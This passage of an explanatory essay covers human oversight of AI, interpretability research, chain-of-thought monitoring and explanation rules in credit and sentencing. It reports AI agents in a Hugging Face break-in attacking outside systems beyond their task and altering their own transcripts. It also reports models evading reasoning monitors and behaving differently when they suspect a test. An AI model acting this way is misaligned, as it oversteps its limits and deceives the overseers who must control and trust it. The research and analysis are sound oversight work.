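The pooled experiments end in June 2023, so they include none of the language models that people now use at work. These models can write a confident explanation for any answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied how far people follow a chatbot based on such a model. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

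In experiments by Shaw and Nave, some participants could ask a chatbot for answers to puzzles whenever they liked, and they did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own judgement.

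Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right did not eliminate the effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise reports that people with AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a recent language model.

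Whether surrender is a mistake depends on the person's task. If the chatbot were right nine times out of ten, people would gain 21 points on average from using it (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15), so somebody who only wants answers should use it. But a company that pays the same person to catch the chatbot's mistakes would get very little for its money. Shaw and Nave's participants did not have the job of catching mistakes, and the experiments did not compare answers with and without reasons. The experiments are evidence of how readily people rely on a language model, and repeating them with people whose task is to review would be useful.

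### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Some researchers think explanations fail because they do not save the reviewer any work. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong exit when the AI also showed its path, since checking whether a path goes through a wall takes much less effort than solving a large maze. People relied on the AI more when the explanation was hard to follow, and less when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus.

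Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, developed the idea further in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that even a perfect description of the model's reasoning may not do this. They also think most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so they expect explanations to help only in some kinds of work.

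This explains much of the evidence. A heat map over the lower left lung shows a doctor which area the network relied on, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, which was her original task. At best the map saves her some searching. It could reveal that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as bone density, but only to someone who treats the map as evidence about the network, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study apparently did not. LIME's highlighted words have the same weakness, because a reader who sees "refreshing" in bold still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the writer liked the beer.

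An AI's answer can be much quicker to check when it cites a source. Suppose the complaints agent drafts a reply saying that a customer may cancel her loan within 14 days, and links to clause 9 of her contract. The reviewer can compare the reply with clause 9 in a minute, when reading the whole contract would take 20. If she has eight hours for 60 replies, she could properly check only 24 without the links. Even if she never missed an error in those, she would catch only about 40 percent of all errors. With the links, she can check every reply and have time left for unusual ones.

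But the link only lets her check what the agent has cited. If the agent cites only clause 9, and clause 22 makes an exception for loans like this one, she will see nothing wrong. The agent may also cite a real clause that does not support its claim, and a reviewer who sees a tidy row of links may not open any of them. A company can at least detect that last problem by recording how often reviewers open the sources.

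The same idea supports giving people other information they can check, such as a supplier's account number or a patient's pulse. In credit, reasons help people find wrong facts much more than wrong predictions. A loan officer who reads that missed payments raised an applicant's risk score can look up whether the applicant missed them, but she can't look up whether two missed payments justify a score of 11 percent.

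### Oversight rules and blame

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often fail to catch errors. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because it can answer objections by saying that a person makes the final decision. Officials and vendors can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

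Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case and reject the use of the algorithm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system may end up absorbing the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it. Her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. For example, a loan officer who signs 300 letters in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If one letter refuses a woman a loan because of somebody else's missed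 payments, the lender can produce the officer's signature, although no one could have found the mistake in that time.

Both arguments are strong against rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring overseers to understand a system's limits and be aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough. The Straits Times reports that many people trust machines even when warned not to, and cites an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a partly automated car hit an object on the road.

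Defenders of oversight reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. In the successful Swedish mammography trial, radiologists had to read the images before seeing the AI's marks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants also did better when they made their own estimates first. In aviation, pilots learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills.

Choosing which cases to review can help as well. Suppose the complaints agent marks 200 of its 1,000 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer reads only those, she corrects 35 errors and spoils about 6 or 7 good drafts, which leaves about 72 wrong replies instead of the 95 left when she reads them all. The other 800 drafts contain so few errors that she would spoil more of them than she corrected. With the time saved, she could probably catch more than half of the errors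 in the marked drafts. However, all 30 errors in the unmarked drafts go out unseen, so if any of them could do serious damage, the lender needs some other check.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with an AI. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, points out that an AI that ranks the options and sets the default has done much of the choosing before anyone approves the result. If staff have to justify every departure from its recommendation, he argues, oversight becomes a formality. He recommends showing them the alternatives and giving them enough evidence to assess the recommendation and a workable way to challenge it. This is an executive's opinion, not backed by experiments, but it fits the idea that people weigh how hard it is to disagree.

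An organisation can test its own reviewers. The lender could take past borrowers who repaid their loans, show loan officers a false score of 11 percent for each, and count how many refusals they question. It could mix in borrowers who defaulted, with their true scores, and count how often the officers approve them. These counts would give it rough values for c and w. Running the test with and without explanations would give the lender better evidence about its own office than any of the published experiments.

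## What can be read inside the most capable models

A lender can test whether explanations help its reviewers. But if its complaints agent runs on a language model, the test won't show whether those explanations describe what the model computed. No readable model can replace a language model, so researchers have to work out what the trained network does. They can use as evidence the numbers inside the network and the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer.

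### Amodei's case for interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that researchers must learn to read models before very capable ones arrive. He thought that systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. He considered it unacceptable for people not to know how such systems work, given how important they would be to the economy and how independently they would act. He worried most about deception, because a model that had learned to behave well only when watched would pass behavioural tests. A scan of its internals, which he compared to an MRI, might still reveal the problem. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027.

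According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, engineers with such a tool could turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating, find out exactly why the model behaved strangely, and watch for deception while people were using it. The newsletter also says the field is very far from this.

Amodei's argument is strongest for faults that a model might hide. A lender doesn't need a scan to find ordinary mistakes in its agent's letters, because reviewers can read the letters. But hidden faults are also the hardest to rule out, since a scan would have to show that nothing in the network produces them. Models have become much more capable since he wrote. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would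 need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron in a language model is much like a unit in the lender's network, and the number it passes on is called its activation. A feature is something about the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is about dogs. Some neurons track several features, so researchers can't simply label the neurons one at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron found in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, or "having several meanings".

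The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent five features. It can represent each feature as a different mixture of the two activations, with the mixtures spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. "Dog" might be (1, 0), "apple" (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" (0.31, −0.95). To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's two numbers and adds the results. When only a dog is present, the dog reading is 1 and the apple reading is 0.31, which is low enough to ignore.

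When an apple and a heart are present together, their activations add up to (0.62, 0). The dog reading is 0.62 and the apple and heart readings are only 0.19 each, so the network detects a dog that isn't there. This rarely matters if apples and hearts don't often occur together. With thousands of neurons, a network can fit in far more features than neurons with little interference. The first neuron responds to dogs, apples and hearts, so anyone who looks at it alone will not find a sensible label for it.

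In 2023 researchers began using sparse autoencoders to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much longer list of candidate features. Its training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (total activity of the features)

The second term keeps most features at zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature. In a tiny model with 512 neurons, they found a feature that seemed to stand for God.

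The method worked less well on real language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that automated scores for such labels can be high even when the structure being labelled is random. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the labelled concept.

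### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded from these results that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents over long stretches of reasoning (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The team proposed that researchers stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead pick a practical problem, find a measurable stand-in for it and try the simplest method first.

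The simplest method is usually a linear probe, which researchers can build for "cat" without knowing how the network recognises cats. They average a layer's activations over many texts about cats, subtract the average for other texts, and treat the difference as the direction for "cat". In a network of three neurons, the direction might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). If a new text produces the activations (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), the probe multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.15, a low reading.

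Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but can still be one layer of defence among several. Even a poor probe is worth adding if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the other checks, but it would provide much less assurance than Amodei wanted. Joshi and colleagues also point out that success on a stand-in problem doesn't show when the method will keep working elsewhere.

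### The dispute over "clean" neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay claiming that the field had given up on single neurons too early. He had helped create the view he now rejects, having co-written the early work on neurons in image models and later led OpenAI's attempt to label the neurons of language models automatically. The essay begins with the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked at the old images again for a single thing they had in common, he saw that the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

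Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing goes on to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a harder case from the essay. A neuron in a very capable model responded to "pr", to some scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that they were "pr" words too. If superposition had produced this mixture, the meanings should have been unrelated.

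His figures are striking. In 2023 he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 percent have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model whose weights are public, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives his estimates as about 90 percent of neuron "poles" with one main job, 7 percent with two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent still unexplained. (A pole is one side of a neuron's range, since its activation can be positive or negative.)

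As thezvi stresses, the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The standard also changed. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a language model could predict its activity fairly well from a written explanation. Now a person working with AI tools judges whether it has one main meaning, and small offshoots are allowed. With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70 percent figure by only about 4 points either way, so the main doubt is about what counts as one meaning.

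Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. *NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. It describes AI agents that sort the texts a neuron responds to, and in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B they found about five clusters of meaning per neuron. Cammarata might call those five clusters one concept with offshoots. A broad enough description fits any collection of texts, so a label should be judged by how well it predicts new cases. "V shape" does fairly well because it rules out the Dobermann and the snail.

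Other studies support parts of his claim. A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce some behaviour. Researchers had mostly traced circuits through the features of sparse autoencoders because they expected neurons to be too tangled. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons need about as few parts. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, report that odd combinations of meaning recur across models with different designs and training, which is evidence that the meanings are not packed together arbitrarily. But they describe these associations as "not-fully-intelligible".

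Nanda's objection about combinations seems more serious than the one about definitions. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more. Even if only 3 percent of neurons are unexplained, when an answer depends on 100 neurons picked at random, the chance that researchers understand all 100 is only about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰). Cammarata replies in effect that the work gets easier as it goes on, because every neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean. He may be right, but nobody has yet explained every neuron in a large model.

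He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come. Henry notes that the figures come from "preliminary audits", and that Goodfire chose by hand the part of a trillion-parameter model that it mapped. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. For now, the essay gives good reason to look at neurons again, but it is much weaker evidence that an auditor could certify a model by reading them.

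### Influence without understanding

Engineers can use a direction to change a model as well as to read it. This is called steering, and the formula is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction such as the one for cats, and α sets how far to move h along v. The rest of the network then runs on the result, h′. With the earlier numbers and α = 1, the activations (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) become (0.9, 0.5, 0.55), and the probe's reading rises from 0.15 to 0.91. A negative α moves h in the opposite direction.

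Suppose the lender's agent promises customers too much. Its vendor could collect generous replies and frank ones, take the difference between their average activations as v, and subtract some of v from the model's activations whenever it writes a reply. If wrong promises fell from 20 per 1,000 letters to 5, the vendor would have a control point with a known direction of effect, which is most of what the thermostat needed. The vendor would still not know whether v represents generosity. The generous replies may also have been warmer, so v may mostly represent warmth. In that case, the agent would promise less but might also write curtly to recently widowed customers.

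Joshi and colleagues describe the problem in terms of three kinds of claim, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use a model's refusals of harmful requests as the example:

- *Association.* Certain activations predict that the model will refuse. Something else may cause both.
- *Intervention.* Changing those activations changes how often it refuses, at least on the prompts researchers tried.
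- *Counterfactual.* For one particular prompt that got past the model's defences, a stated change would have made it refuse.

A probe may predict a model's refusals very well even when steering along the same direction does little to change them. A direction that does change refusals can be used to influence the model, but Joshi and colleagues say this doesn't prove that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that steering will work against new kinds of attack. Other explanations could fit the same result equally well.

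Anthropic used steering in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in 2025. As Henry recounts, researchers put the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of the scenarios its responses mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers then steered it away from directions they associated with that suspicion, some of which came from comparing "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario". The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases. Its predecessor had misbehaved in about 11 percent.

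The researchers also steered along random directions, which had neither effect, so general damage to the network is unlikely to have caused the misbehaviour. This doesn't prove that the original directions represent only awareness of a test, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, the experiment gave people deciding about a release information that the clean run of 100 trials could not. That run was reassuring only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, and steering gave them reason to question that assumption even though nobody understood the whole mechanism.

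### Written reasoning as a partial window

The text that a model writes before its answer is much easier to read than its activations, and on some problems the answer depends on that text. Language models produce text one token at a time, computing each token with a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next token. On easier problems the model could answer without the text, so the text may leave out what determined the answer.

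In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called models' written reasoning an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read the reasoning can do far better than those that see only actions and final answers. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them improved monitoring further.

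In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered what seemed to be another reason for confidence. A model that could shape its reasoning at will could leave out anything a monitor might look for. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in particular ways, and they mostly failed to follow the instructions.

That reassurance ended about six months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and ran more than 13,000 tasks of this type on it. When its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 percent of cases, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The rate was 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. The Stack quotes the company's finding that Astra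 often produces shorter reasoning that tends to "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and more often leaves its reasoning empty or nearly empty.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so it shows more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less or wrote less of what the monitors look for.

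### Why the reasoning became less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can shape the reasoning it does write. Models with better basic training are better at solving problems without written reasoning. The study measures that training by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. A model with lower perplexity gets more done per token, so it needs to write less.

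Some changes to network design have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send the same token through some layers several times. A model that sends a token through 40 layers three times can take 120 steps before writing anything. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

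The second measure, a model's control over its reasoning text, rises with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

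The study appears to conflict with OpenAI's position in September, when The Stack reported that the company was confident changes in Astra's design had not caused the decline. Both could be true, since a design change could improve silent reasoning in general without explaining the drop in this model. Outsiders can't check, because they have neither Astra's weights nor versions of it with different designs. Whatever the cause, the trend has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that a newer version is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, although monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

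### The cost of keeping it legible

A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it gives a monitor more to read. The longer reasoning takes more computing power, which OpenAI's researchers call a "monitorability tax". Suppose a large model costs €10 per million tokens and writes 500 tokens for each complaint, while a small one costs €2 per million and writes 5,000. The large model then costs half a cent per complaint and the small one costs one cent. A lender with 1,000 complaints a day would pay an extra €5, which is worth it if the monitor catches even one bad letter. A company that answers 100 million requests a day would pay an extra €500,000, and its users would wait longer for answers.

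Training might reduce this cost. The obvious method, penalising a model whenever a monitor spots bad intentions, can backfire because the model may simply learn not to write them down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own answer. The amount of information is

I(reasoning; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

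where H is uncertainty measured in bits. If an agent approves half of all refund requests, somebody who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next decision. If reading the reasoning lets her predict the decision with 90 percent confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carried 0.53.

They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had no such problem. The main weakness is that a sentence such as "I will refuse this refund" predicts the answer perfectly but gives no reason for it. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra, or how much that would cost.

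A developer that accepts these drawbacks alone may lose customers to a faster, cheaper rival. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 warning, which called for reports on monitorability. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice already provides for such reports to be filed with the European AI Office. The regulator could learn from such a report that a model had become harder to monitor, but the report wouldn't make the model's reasoning more readable.

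### What the Hugging Face investigators could read

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning when they have nothing else from inside the model. Two outside groups, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and the message board the agents had used. They had no record of the model's activations and couldn't ask new questions of the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

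The transcripts were still very informative. VandeHei and Allen quote one in which an agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Investigators could hardly have distinguished this agent, by its actions alone, from one that had mistaken the target for part of the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's work on the case, said the investigation would have been severely hampered without the written reasoning.

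But the transcripts were written by the systems under investigation. METR found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. There was also too much text for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". An agent that writes "peers doing it" also may not have acted for that reason. To test that, researchers could have removed the remark about the other agents from the transcript and run the model again to see whether it still continued, but that would have required access to the model.

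OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, reading the text in time would have been enough to stop the agents, without anyone needing to understand the network. This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns a model that wrote a good deal down. The same monitoring would probably have less text to examine on Astra.

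Recording every activation isn't practical. In a model with 60 layers of 8,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, every token would add about a megabyte, compared with a few bytes of text. But investigators don't need a recording if they have the transcript and the weights, because rerunning the same text through the same network gives nearly the same activations. A developer could keep the weights of any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators run it under security controls. It would also need to store the transcripts where the agents can't reach them, since an altered transcript would produce the wrong activations.

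## Credit, courts and medicine

Lenders, judges and doctors face different rules about how much people need to know about a system, and the severity of a possible mistake does not explain the differences. They all decide about one person at a time, their mistakes can ruin or end a life, and somebody usually has time to review the decision. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, while judges in Wisconsin may read a risk score from a secret formula, and hospitals may use image-reading software that nobody can explain if a regulator has accepted the evidence for it.

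### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

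The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, though most applicants would want to know. Naming "length of residence" is enough. The lender must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She learns which facts to check and may find that one is wrong, but the lender does not have to persuade her that the fact was worth counting.

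The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the real ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether to give the reason as "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The answer was neither, because the actual reason was uncertainty about future income. An applicant who believed she earned too little might look for a better-paid job, which would not have solved the problem.

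A lender that scores applicants with a points table can find its reasons for denying credit by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from the average for a comparison group. The CFPB accepts as that group either people who scored at or just above the pass mark or all applicants.

| | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
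| Payment history | 20 | 35 | −15 | 38 | −18 |
| Time in job | 15 | 25 | −10 | 27 | −12 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 33 | −3 | 45 | −15 |
| Savings | 10 | 12 | −2 | 20 | −10 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first is payment history. The second is time in job if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, or existing debt if it compares the applicant with everybody. Both letters are lawful, so even a model that anyone can read does not determine a single list of reasons.

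A neural network has no points to subtract, but the lender can use SHAP instead, with one of the same two groups as the baseline. For the woman who scored 11 percent, SHAP identified her missed payments and her short time in her job, so an American lender could name both. The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons. Neither comparison can be made on a neural network, however, so it is unclear what SHAP's results should be similar to.

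The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. An endnote adds that post hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

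Lenders can do part of that validation by changing one fact at a time and running the network again. Either an average time in her job or no missed payments would have brought the woman under the limit, so both reasons are real. A computer could test the other 198 facts the same way within seconds, although this method would miss facts that matter only in combination.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders may not explain a credit decision by just ticking the nearest item on the checklist in the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops should probably name the kind of shop, not just write "purchasing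 history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court. The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were statements of policy and could not create any. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons and make no exception for any technology, so a court could reach the bureau's old conclusion from the regulation alone. But lenders no longer have an explicit warning that using an opaque model does not excuse them from giving those reasons.

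Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One does affect opaque models, because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that hurt one group more than others, even if the lender did not mean to discriminate. Individual notices are a poor substitute for that test, since a hundred women could each receive a letter accurately citing time in their jobs as the reason for refusal, and none of them would learn that the network refuses women more often than men.

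### What bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors want evidence about the model as a whole, mainly to protect the bank. For 15 years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a letter that told banks to validate their models and have independent experts challenge them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

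The new guidance keeps the expert challenge. It also recommends that banks test a model before its first use, compare its predictions with outcomes, and watch for deterioration. Reviewers can examine the theory behind a design to assess whether it is sound. For models where that is impractical, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore support an opaque network by comparing it with other models, much as Rudin proposes.

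The guidance defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model, so a network that turns away good borrowers for bad reasons could pass a review if the bank profited from its other loans. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the agencies still advise it to learn broadly how the model works and to monitor its results.

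The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls for these systems from their general risk management. A large American bank would therefore have detailed advice about a single-purpose credit-scoring network but very little about a complaints agent built on a language model.

### The European ruling on credit scores

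In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice what this phrase means, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

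The agency has to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

A lender with an opaque network can write to the woman, "With an average time in your job you would have scored 7 percent, and we would have approved the loan." The lender would probably need several such statements, since one about her job would not reveal that the missed payments mattered too. She would still learn more than from an American notice, because she would see how her data affected the outcome.

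The ruling also limits what firms can withhold. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a firm that claims it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right of access against the firm's interest in each case and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

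This right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but the lender probably can't avoid it just by having a loan officer sign every letter. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act, where it applies, doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

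### A secret formula at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

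Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula the owner kept secret. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups of offenders and took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that he could check the public records and his own answers used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

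The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can safely stay in the community under supervision, and on what conditions. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor about supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must also carry written warnings:

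- the owner has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors
- the scores describe groups, and cannot pick out a particular high-risk person
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin
- its developers did not design it for sentencing

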